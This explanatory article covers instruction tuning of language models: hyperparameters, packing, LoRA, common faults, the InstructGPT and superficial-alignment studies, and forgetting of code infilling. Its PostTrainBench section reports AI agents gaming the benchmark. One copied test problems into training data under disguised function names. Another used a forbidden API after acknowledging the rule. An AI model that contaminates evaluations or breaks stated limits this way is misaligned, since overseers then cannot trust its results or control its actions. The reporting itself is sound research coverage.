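The large recipes of 2025 and 2026 have millions of examples and often long responses, so these results give their developers little reason to train without the mask. A small team with a thousand long bug reports and short fixes could reasonably try training with and without it. However, AlpacaEval measures how well a response reads to a judge, so the team should run tests on the fixes each model produces before choosing.

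### Learning rate and epochs

A learning rate that is too low barely changes the base model, while one that is too high damages what the model learned in pretraining. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the peak in pretraining. The rate climbs to that peak over the first 100 updates and then falls gradually to 3 × 10⁻⁶.

Learning rates do not carry over well between models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher rates than those in an earlier recipe for Llama 3.1. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the developers tried five rates from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, and 4 × 10⁻⁶ did best. Rates also vary with model size. *Reasoning Core* (2026) uses 10⁻⁴ for models with 135 and 360 million parameters and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for models with one to three billion.

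The practical way to choose a learning rate is to try several. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open models, describes how its developers did this for their reasoning models. They trained at a range of rates, compared the results on benchmarks, and then checked how the best candidates behaved on a set of informal questions. The final model was a weighted average of the parameters from two runs with different learning rates.

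The number of epochs, or passes through the data, varies more between recipes. In *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tuned coding models on recorded agent runs for up to four epochs.

| Recipe | Peak learning rate | Epochs | Sequence length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo Hybrid*, 7B | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 32K |
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 64K |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 131,072 |
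| Liang and colleagues | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | up to 4 | 32,768 |
| *Dory1.0-4B* | 1 × 10⁻⁵, constant | 9 | 262,144 |

The Olmo 3 developers stopped at two epochs to avoid overfitting, but Dory1.0-4B kept improving well beyond that. Between the first epoch and the ninth, its score rose from 4.2% to 13.5% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, and from 13.1% to 18.1% on SciCode, which tests scientific programming. The nine-epoch model received nine times as many updates as the one-epoch model, so the comparison doesn't show that repeating examples is better than adding new ones.

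*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) holds the number of updates fixed at 51,200. A copy of Olmo3-7B trained once on 51,200 reasoning examples scored 13.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Another copy, trained 16 times on 3,200 examples, scored 40.0%.

Most of that gain came from the model finishing more of its answers. After one epoch, only 30.8% of answers reached an end marker, compared with 98.6% after 16. Among the finished answers, accuracy was 43.0% after one epoch and 40.6% after 16. The one-epoch model probably finished its answers to easier questions, so the 16-epoch model may have improved at the science as well. But the result is much better evidence that repetition teaches a model to complete a long response than that it teaches new knowledge.

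### Packing

Examples vary in length, but a GPU processes a batch as rows of equal length. Three examples of 200, 300 and 500 tokens, each padded to 1,024, take up 3,072 positions for 1,000 tokens of text. Packing puts all three in one row. The training code then has to keep them separate, or the model will use the first example as context for the second.

The LLM-jp-4 developers joined all the examples in each dataset end to end, cut the result into chunks of 64K tokens and discarded the incomplete chunk at the end. This is simple and needs no padding, but most cuts fall in the middle of an example, and the later part starts a new chunk without its instruction. This affects about one in 65 examples if they are 1,000 tokens long, and about one in four if they are 16,000 tokens long. Examples with reasoning tend to be longer. In Olmo Hybrid's training sets, they average about ten times as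 many tokens as examples without it.

Packing also changes what a batch size means. Mellum2's batch of 64 rows contains about 8.4 million tokens, so its instruction tuning on 47 billion tokens took only about 5,600 updates. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer* tuned on OSS-Instruct pairs without packing, so its batch of 32 contained 32 examples of at most 1,024 tokens each. Copying a batch size or learning rate from one setup to the other would give a very different training run.

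### Full training and LoRA

Full training updates every parameter and takes a lot of memory, because the usual optimisers store a gradient and two running averages for each parameter as well as the parameter itself. Liang and colleagues used eight Nvidia A100 data-centre GPUs, with about 80 gigabytes of memory each, for full training of models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, it uses

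$$W' = W + BA$$

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 16, the correction has 131,072 parameters and W has almost 16.8 million. Gradients and running averages are needed only for that 0.8%. A variant called QLoRA saves more by storing the frozen parameters in 4 bits each. After training, a developer can add BA to W, so the tuned model runs as fast as before.

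However, the correction can change W in at most r independent directions. This is more likely to be enough for learning a response format than for learning an unfamiliar programming language. LoRA is a sensible first choice for someone with one GPU. If the results are disappointing, trying a larger r takes fewer computing resources than moving to full training.

### Faults and their symptoms

Several common faults leave the training loss looking normal, so they tend to show up only when someone reads the model's output.

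If the chat template used at inference differs from the one used in training, the model may answer badly, print pieces of the template's markers or continue the user's message. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), four small base models averaged 20.4% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems with a chat template and 45.0% without one. Both prompts contained solved problems, so the unfamiliar template probably explains most of the gap. Developers can catch a mismatch by printing one complete training sequence and one complete prompt from the harness, markers included, and comparing them token by token.

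If a model answers correctly but then keeps generating text, sometimes including the user's next message, it may never have been trained on its end-of-turn marker. This can happen when the training code pads short sequences with copies of the marker and masks all of them, including the real one at the end of the turn. In the worked example, the mean loss would then cover only `items` and `[::-1]`, so the model would not learn to stop. The other possibility is that the mask is correct but the model needs more training, as Olmo3-7B did after one epoch.

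Truncation causes a similar problem. When an example exceeds the maximum length, many programs cut off its end, which removes the end marker and often the last lines of code. The model then learns that functions can break off halfway. Some examples are already incomplete before training because the model that wrote them reached its output limit. The Olmo 3 developers regenerated incomplete reasoning traces with a limit of 32K tokens, up from 16K, and discarded any that were still unfinished.

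When a model overfits, its training loss usually keeps falling while its loss on held-out examples rises. The model may also reproduce phrases or whole solutions from its training set. A rising held-out loss is a reason to test earlier checkpoints, but it should not be the only basis for choosing a checkpoint, because a model can get worse at predicting the exact wording of a reference answer while solving more problems.

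### PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench, by Rank and colleagues, tests whether AI agents can carry out post-training themselves. It uses the four small base models that did so badly inside a chat template. An agent gets one of these models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters), one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 GPU. The agent gets no starter code or training data and chooses its own method. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. A language model checks each run, and any that breaks these rules gets the base model's score.

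The seven target benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming, tool calls, creative writing and health advice. Pairing each with four base models gives 28 tasks per agent. The average gives more weight to benchmarks where official tuning brings smaller gains.

The base models average 7.5%, and their developers' tuned versions average 51.1%. The best agent in the 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness, reached 23.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had scored 17.1%. Stronger agents have come out since the early 2026 result, and Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page charts newer submissions from the public leaderboard.

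Much of the agents' gain came from formatting. Given solved examples and no chat template, the untrained base models averaged 18.1%, which only five of the agent setups beat. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent can reach around 30% just by teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers correctly. They think matching the official models will probably take reinforcement learning or training on a stronger model's outputs.

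In one run with a deadline, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. It found the OSS-Instruct data through a web search, wrote a filter for more than 70 function names from the benchmark, and started LoRA training on 203,178 examples for two epochs. That job was too large to finish in time. It timed out at 38% after nearly six hours, more than half the time the agent had. The agent then cut the training to 20,000 examples and one epoch, and the resulting model scored 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, it started a last run on 30,000 examples for two epochs, which reached 37.3%.

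Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and only Claude models added reinforcement learning. The agents' use of LoRA varied more, with GPT-5.3 Codex using it in nearly every task and Gemini 3.1 Pro using full fine-tuning in about two thirds. Gemini scored higher on HumanEval (40.2% against 29.1%), but the agents chose their own data and ran in different harnesses, so the gap is weak evidence about LoRA's effect.

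Agents sometimes beat the official models on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a tool-calling benchmark, where Google's tuned version scores 67%. The comparison favors the agent because, unlike Google, it was not building a general assistant. In some other runs, the agent trained on the benchmark's test data, apparently misled by a public file labelled "train" that contained the test questions.

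The checks flagged violations by Claude Opus 4.6 in 12 of 84 runs, including eight on HumanEval. In one case it had copied test problems into its training data and added a suffix to the function names. GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a rule that allowed it to use OpenAI's API only for evaluation. About two and a half hours into one run, it wrote that it was not allowed to generate training data with the API. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the model's context window.

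## Checking how the model now responds to commands

A lower training loss shows that a model has become better at predicting the responses in its training set. To check whether it also carries out new commands, developers give the base and tuned models the same unseen requests and compare the results. OpenAI published an early comparison of this kind for InstructGPT in 2022.

### InstructGPT against GPT-3

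InstructGPT's three training stages were supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning. For the reward model, labelers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs. For a prompt x with a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋, the reward model r minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_+) - r(x, y_-)\big)$$

where σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the model's probabilities close to those from the supervised stage, since a model that drifts too far can find text that scores well only because the reward model misjudges it.

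Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Labelers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Among the largest models, InstructGPT ranked first, followed by the model with supervised tuning only, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, and GPT-3 without one. Supervised tuning alone beat prompting, although two of the researchers spent only an hour each looking for a good prompt.

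The labelers had also written the demonstrations, so they might have rewarded their own habits. OpenAI therefore hired a second group that produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often. Both groups came from the same staffing companies, so this is a modest check. The kind of request in the training data mattered more. When Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets, labelers preferred InstructGPT to those models in 78% and 79% of comparisons, respectively. The datasets consist largely of classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

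On standard benchmarks, InstructGPT often did worse than GPT-3. These are zero-shot scores for the 175-billion-parameter models:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised tuning only | Reinforcement learning | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
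| HellaSwag, choosing an ending (accuracy, %) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

F1 and BLEU measure how closely an output's wording matches a reference. The last column differs from the one before it because OpenAI mixed ordinary pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, which recovered much of the lost performance.

A model can score lower zero-shot and still be able to do the task. With solved examples in the prompt, the supervised model scored 35.9 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 35.3. The supervised model evidently still had the ability, and without examples it probably answered in a form that F1 penalises, such as a full sentence where the reference is two words. The model with plain reinforcement learning scored only 27.8 with the same examples, so it had lost some of the ability itself.

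InstructGPT also answered questions about code more reliably than GPT-3, though code made up a tiny part of its tuning data. Labelers generally skipped prompts that needed expertise they lacked. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure this ability, and the answer they print to a question about a list in a Python function is slightly wrong. Still, the model can hardly have learned to read Python from so few examples, so it must have learned that in pretraining, and tuning made it use the knowledge when asked.

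### Tuning with parts left out

If pretraining already supplies the knowledge, a model may need little instruction tuning. Hewitt and colleagues tested how little is enough by leaving parts of it out. In their first experiment, they took 1,030 instruction-response pairs from LIMA, replaced every instruction with an empty string and trained Llama-2-7B on the responses, so the training data didn't show which request each response answered.

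A language model then compared answers to new instructions from the model trained on responses alone with those from a Llama-2-7B tuned on complete instruction-response pairs. Two equally good models would each win half the time. After correcting for answer length, the model trained on responses alone won 43.3% of its comparisons, while the base model won 2.4% against the same Llama-2-7B.

Two simple explanations failed. One was that responses reveal the instruction by restating the question, but just under 10% of responses begin this way, and removing the restatements barely changed the result on a second base model, OLMo-7B-Feb2024 (43.3% against 43.7%). The other was that the template's "user" and "assistant" markers cue the model, but renaming them to A and B left Llama-2-7B at 41.8%.

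Base models already rank an instruction's own response above a response to a different instruction about as often as tuned models do. An invented example shows how this could make training on responses alone enough to get a model to follow instructions. After "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", a base model might assign a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ to another request for a recipe, 10⁻²⁰ to a good tiramisu recipe and 10⁻³⁰ to an explanation of kickball. If training multiplies the probability of everything that reads like an answer by 10¹⁰, the recipe rises to 10⁻¹⁰ and becomes the most likely of the three, while the kickball explanation rises only to 10⁻²⁰.

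In the second experiment, Hewitt and colleagues kept the instructions but trained on one narrow task at a time. The table gives win rates against the same base model tuned on LIMA.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
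| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When asked how the US states got their names, the model tuned on Python answered the question instead of writing a program. The model tuned on mathematics also answered ordinary questions in prose, but it tended to end with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did. The only exception was the model tuned on chess, which replied to almost everything with a chess game.

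These win rates are low, and the opponent was only a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on 1,030 training pairs. They show that narrow tuning produces some general instruction following, but they don't show that it produces a good assistant. A base model tuned on code alone will also respond to requests that have nothing to do with code. Hewitt and colleagues advise testing such a model as thoroughly as a general chatbot.

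Their third experiment involved no training at all. They multiplied the base model's probability for each possible next token w, given the text x so far, by a probability computed from three hand-written rules:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first rule steadily raises the probability of ending the response as it gets longer. The second changes the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts, and the third penalises tokens that have already occurred in the response. With all three rules, Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 24.4% against the tuned model. Removing the first rule lowered the win rate to 10.4%, removing only the second lowered it to 16.3%, and removing only the third lowered it to 14.3%.

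The researchers adjusted the rules by hand on a separate set of instructions, but none of the rules contains information about how to answer a request. A good part of the difference between a base model and a passable assistant is therefore that the assistant stops on time, doesn't repeat itself and avoids a few bad openings.

### The tokens that change

One can also check which tokens in a finished answer were made possible by tuning. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 instructions, always choosing its most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the same instruction and the answer so far, and recorded how it ranked the chat model's token.

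The base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Most of the remaining tokens were matters of style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". The base model also ranked most of the content words first, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about a dog breed. Differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. Two models that had only supervised tuning gave similar results, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause.

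This method doesn't show whether the base model would start an answer on its own, because it always continues text that the chat model has written. After "Thank you for asking! The", an answer is the natural continuation. The 77.7% therefore shows only that the base model can continue an answer.

A small share of changed tokens can also decide the result. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to a weak chess program that agrees with a strong one on 95% of moves but may have no simple way to find the other 5%. In code, one wrong comparison operator can make a program fail.

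Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour from base models without further training. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, contains a description of a helpful assistant and three questions with carefully styled answers. OpenAI's models scored the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety.

| Base model | URIAL prompt | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|
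| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |

The style of the examples accounted for much of the difference in scores. Llama-2-7B scored 2.90 with a bare template and 3.18 with ordinary examples. The scores also measure clarity and engagement, which favours a prompt that demonstrates those qualities. All the open models in the study, with or without URIAL, were weak on coding and mathematics. Lin and colleagues write that tuning may still be necessary for those tasks and for interactive agents.

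Models that write out long reasoning differ more from base models. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated the token comparison with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and several 1.5-billion-parameter models. The small base model's first choice differed from the large model's token at about 20% of positions early in a response, and this share later rose to about 30% and stayed there. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed closely with the large one throughout, so size alone does not explain the difference.

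Many of the differing tokens were words such as "wait" and "alternatively" at the start of a sentence. Tokens counted as stylistic may still affect the answer. For example, "wait" can lead a model to recheck a calculation and correct it.

### Changes inside the model

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which updates the numbers that represent each token. Attention is the part of a layer that lets one token's representation draw on earlier tokens. Researchers can compare the representations and attention before and after tuning.

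*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that tuned models attend more sharply to the words of the instruction. This fits the idea that tuning teaches a model to treat a request as something to act on. The 2026 paper compares base and supervised fine-tuned versions of four OLMo2 models and Mistral-7B, layer by layer.

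The researchers found the largest changes near the output. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo2, a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical structure stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. When they fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version themselves, its attention parameters changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones. This agrees with the token studies, since the last layers most directly affect the choice of the next word.

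However, training only the last layers does not work well. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five blocks and added LoRA corrections to some of them, keeping the number of trainable parameters roughly constant. On GSM8K, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.5% with corrections in only the last block and 19% with corrections in all five. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% with corrections in one middle block, compared with 28% in all five. So the layers that change most during ordinary tuning are not necessarily the best ones to train.

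I would not choose layers for a coding model on this evidence. At its best setting, the 32-billion-parameter model scored only 32%, less than the 7-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the training left much of the larger model's ability unused. In another test, the researchers swapped blocks of layers between the base and tuned models. MMLU scores changed by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, too little to show where instruction following is located.

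### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The results on responses, rules and tokens all support LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost everything in pretraining and tuning mainly selects a format. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) divide the hypothesis into three claims in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*: that all knowledge comes from pretraining, that later training teaches style and no new abilities, and that a few examples are enough to reach the best performance on a task. They object that the evidence came mostly from chat, where judges compare open-ended answers, and instead study tasks whose answers a program can check.

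They tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that require combining facts. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. Such growth has to end before 100%, but it had not visibly ended within the range they tested. For coding, they used up to 10,000 pairs that a model had written from open-source snippets, and the score on an extended version of HumanEval followed the same pattern.

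To see what improved, the researchers had GPT-4o classify the wrong answers of Llama-3 models. Formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling with more data and accounted for most of the change in total mistakes.

The clearest result comes from two copies of Llama-3-8B, one tuned on LIMA's general pairs and the other on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The first copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems and the second 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the first copy's in 84.4% of cases and the second's in 0.24%. It favored full, chatty explanations even when the answer was wrong. It did prefer the more accurate model on the fact-combining questions, so judges are not always this far off. Still, a preference score like this shouldn't count as evidence that a model has become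 better at programming.

Showing that the extra examples taught the model anything new is harder, because in one of the study's own tests, tuning raised accuracy without supplying the facts being tested. The researchers wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training cutoff. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly, and a copy tuned on older multi-step questions answered 32%, though its tuning data contained none of the events. Some of the facts may have been in the model's original training data despite the cutoff, or tuning may have improved its guesses.

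Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training, rejects the word "superficial" but agrees that pretraining is important. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (Interconnects, 2025), Lambert describes post-training as extracting and amplifying useful behaviour that the base model already has. Lambert compares this to a Formula 1 team that starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then gains a lot of speed by improving the aerodynamics. Lambert's example is OLMoE, a model whose average score in post-training tests rose from 35 to 48 between two versions that shared most of their pretraining.

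Lambert considers reinforcement learning the best evidence against superficiality. Using it on a few thousand mathematics problems can improve a model more than training on millions of worked solutions, and the long reasoning that results is far more than a change of tone. Lambert also admits that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, since the pretraining data may have contained it. The disagreement with LIMA is therefore mainly about how much a model can improve after the first thousand examples, and the measurements by Raghavendra and colleagues support Lambert on this.

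### Measuring the hypothesis in bytes

Part of this dispute comes from words such as "knowledge" and "superficial", which have no agreed measure. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with the length of a computer program. The complexity of a task T at a target score δ, given a model with parameters θ, is the length of the shortest program P that uses the model and reaches that score:

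$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{length}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The model and standard Python libraries do not count towards the program's length. Under this definition, the hypothesis holds for a task if a program that solves it would have to be very long without the model but can be short with it.

The researchers wrote three kinds of program. One puts examples into a prompt, another trains the model on a small dataset stored in the program, and the third adds stored LoRA parameters. The programs compress their text using the model's own predictions, so a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. In the earlier worked example, the model gave the three-token response `items[::-1]` a probability of 0.1, so storing it would take about 3.3 bits. Examples to which the model already assigns high probability therefore take almost no space.

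No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so all the measured lengths are upper limits. These are some of the results for models fresh from pretraining:

| Model | Task | Score reached | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 72.2% | 0.5 KB |
| Olmo3-32B | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.4% | about 151 KB |
| Olmo3-7B | English to French | 34.4 BLEU | 0.5 KB |
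| Olmo3-7B | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.6%, its best | about 625 KB |
| Olmo3-7B | Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 68.5%, its best | about 3.1 MB |
| SmolLM3, 3B | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 58.4%, its best | about 6.2 GB |

Without adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems, and Olmo3-7B scored 22.6 on translation. Half a kilobyte is about the length of a short paragraph, and much of it is the Python script, so the examples take up very little space.

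The first two rows offer some support to both sides of the argument. A tiny program brings Olmo3-32B to 72.2%, as defenders of the hypothesis would expect. Gaining the next six points takes a program about 275 times as long, which is consistent with the slow gains that Raghavendra and colleagues measured.

The 6.2 GB figure deserves less weight. It is roughly the size of SmolLM3, as if the program stored a new value for every parameter. The compressed GSM8K training set is only about 4 MB, so a much shorter program could probably retrain the model to a similar score.

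Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that after post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 KB hardly improved the models. The best scores also rose. SmolLM3's went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. By this measure, post-training mainly shortens the program needed for good performance, so a user who would have needed a large set of examples can get the same result with a short prompt.

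Post-training itself still involved a lot of data. The Olmo3 family's post-training used 45 billion tokens, about 180 GB by the researchers' estimate, and included reinforcement learning. Much of the information that the short program no longer has to contain is now in the model's parameters. Both models' post-training data also included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, which probably explains part of the effect. None of the tasks involved writing code, so the results don't directly show how many examples a coding model needs.

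### Instruction data in pretraining

All these comparisons assume that the base model has had no instruction tuning, which is doubtful wherever developers mix instruction data into pretraining. A model already trained on a million instructions with responses may need little further tuning or prompting to answer requests. Its success with 1,000 examples, or with URIAL's three, would then reflect that earlier training rather than how much a model learns about following commands from ordinary text.

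Instruction data also raises the base model's score, which makes later tuning look less useful than it was. Someone comparing two base models can also mistakenly credit one model's design for a higher score that came from its training data.

Outside researchers cannot rule this out for Llama-2-7B, because they do not know everything in its training data. In the three-rule experiment, the rules lowered the probability of words such as "I", "We" and "should" because base models used them to begin unwarranted refusals. This is suspicious because refusing a harmless request is typical of a tuned assistant, though people on forums also turn down requests.

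OLMo-7B-Feb2024 gives stronger evidence, since its developers did not intentionally include instruction data. Training on responses alone raised its win rate from 4.7% to 43.7%, about the same as for Llama-2-7B. Before tuning, it ranked the right response above another instruction's response in 74.5% of cases, compared with 74.3% afterwards. These effects therefore do not require deliberately included instruction data. However, any large web corpus probably contains some similar material, since ordinary web text includes many questions with answers, and a crawl from 2023 or later may include conversations that people copied from ChatGPT.

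The task-complexity results have a related problem, because the pretrained checkpoints come from the end of the first training stage and the post-trained ones come after several more. These stages include 150 billion tokens of further training before post-training began for Olmo3-7B, and 3.2 trillion for SmolLM3. Part of the fall in program length may have happened during this further training.

A cleaner test would be to pretrain two models, one on a full corpus and one on a copy with everything that resembles an instruction and its response removed, and then tune both in the same way. This is expensive, and the removal would also take out much useful text. Without such a test, whether an ability counts as "learned in pretraining" depends partly on where a developer draws the line between pretraining and tuning. If a company moves its million instruction pairs from the tuning stage to the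 last weeks of pretraining, the finished model may hardly change, but the superficial alignment hypothesis will fit it better.

### Right form and stated constraints

Much of the evidence that tuning needs little data concerns whether a model answers at all. Satisfying every part of a request is harder. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT got worse when an instruction contained several explicit constraints, as in a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also had trouble writing a summary with a given number of sentences. Ouyang and colleagues reported these problems as general observations and did not measure them, but labelers overwhelmingly preferred this same model to GPT-3.

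If a model has a 0.9 probability of satisfying each constraint, independently of the others, it satisfies all the constraints in a five-constraint request only 59% of the time. A judge who reads the answer for overall quality may not notice a constraint that the model missed.

The difference is easy to see in code. Suppose a user writes: "Write a Python function `merge(a, b)` that combines two dictionaries. Values from `b` take priority. Do not modify either input. Reply with code only." A base model might continue with another exercise, which would be the wrong form. A tuned model might write this:

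```python
def merge(a, b):
    a.update(b)
    return a
```

The reply has the right form, with no text around the code, and the function returns the right dictionary. A test that checks only the returned value would pass. But the function changes `a`, even though the user had prohibited this. A second test that compares the inputs before and after the call would catch the change.

IFEval tests whether a model follows constraints, separately from the overall quality of its response. Its prompts include rules that a program can check, such as writing only in lowercase or using no commas. In the task-complexity study, the pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program about five times as long to reach its best score on IFEval as on GSM8K. Learning to follow many different rules took more information than learning to present solutions to school mathematics, at least with the programs the researchers found.

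A high IFEval score does not show that a response is useful. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also adapted a copy of Olmo3-7B with random parameters, which had learned nothing from pretraining. It reached 1.1% on GSM8K but 26.6% on IFEval, because even nonsense can satisfy some constraints, such as avoiding commas. Evaluations that check constraints therefore also need to test whether the response accomplishes the task.

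An evaluation of a coding model should record separately whether the response has the requested form and ends properly, whether the code passes its tests, and whether it satisfies each stated constraint. The comparison should include the base model with a few solved examples in its prompt, since a zero-shot comparison mostly measures form. If only the form and ending improve, more training examples of the same kind are unlikely to be the best use of effort. Form still matters inside an agent, because the harness can act only on a tool call it can parse.

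## Measuring what tuning makes worse

Instruction tuning can weaken abilities that appear in neither the training data nor the evaluation. InstructGPT's lower scores on several standard benchmarks were an early sign. In coding models, the best-documented loss is of the ability to fill gaps in existing code. Post-training also tends to make a model's answers more alike and its confidence less reliable.

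### Why new training damages old skills

A model uses the same parameters for everything it does, so an update that makes the tuning examples more likely can also worsen its output on other text. The tuning loss does not show this damage because it covers only the tuning examples. Researchers call the damage catastrophic forgetting, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) traces research on it back to at least 1989.

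Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a 2-million-parameter model on four tasks in turn: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000. The model lost its earlier skills with each new task. In a second run, they had the model generate examples of the earlier tasks before each new stage and added these to the training data, and it kept all its skills. The model had enough capacity for all four tasks, but it forgot the earlier ones in the first run because the loss gave them no weight.

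However, a model can run out of room to learn new things without losing old ones. Marek and colleagues also tuned two small models on Spanish while penalising changes to their earlier predictions. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Small models that developers train for a very long time, so that they are cheap to run, are closer to the second model.

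A lower learning rate reduces forgetting but takes proportionally more updates. LoRA does not always reduce forgetting. A 205-million-parameter model tuned on mathematical text learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full training.

### Filling a gap in code

Infilling means writing the missing piece of code between a given beginning and a given end, as an editor's autocomplete does. Base models learn it in pretraining from rearranged files. A program cuts a file into three parts and moves the middle to the end, with a marker before each part, so the model can predict the middle as ordinary next tokens after reading both sides. Here is a small gap:

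```python
def mean(values):
    total = 0
    for v in values:
        # missing line
    return total / len(values)
```

The missing line is `total += v`, and the model has to stop right after it. Instruction tuning mostly rewards complete answers, often with an explanation. If a tuned model adds the sentence "This sums the values", the joined program will not run, even though it contains the right line.

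In June 2026, Chang and colleagues compared the base and official tuned versions of seven open coding models from the Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families on three infilling benchmarks. HumanEval Infilling removes a line from a short Python solution. SAFIM removes blocks, conditions and library calls from programs in four languages. The third removes one line from a class in the ClassEval collection and accepts only an exact match. They also tested guided completion, in which a whole ClassEval method is missing but a comment describes what it should do. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved before and after tuning.

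| Model | HumanEval Infilling | SAFIM | ClassEval, missing line | ClassEval, missing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 43.4 → 61.9 | 39.6 → 40.2 | 74.9 → 67.4 | 37.9 → 48.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 71.0 → 61.9 | 48.0 → 46.4 | 79.9 → 74.9 | 35.9 → 58.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 73.3 → 54.9 | 62.9 → 55.3 | 82.5 → 78.8 | 36.1 → 63.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 73.0 → 70.3 | 69.7 → 57.4 | 84.2 → 80.1 | 54.8 → 59.6 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | unclear | 47.5 → 26.8 | 72.9 → 70.9 | 30.3 → 36.6 |
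| DeepSeek 6.7B | unclear | 60.3 → 23.6 | 78.3 → 77.5 | 47.5 → 57.8 |
| DeepSeek 33B | unclear | 64.3 → 11.0 | 79.9 → 79.5 | 56.6 → 60.4 |

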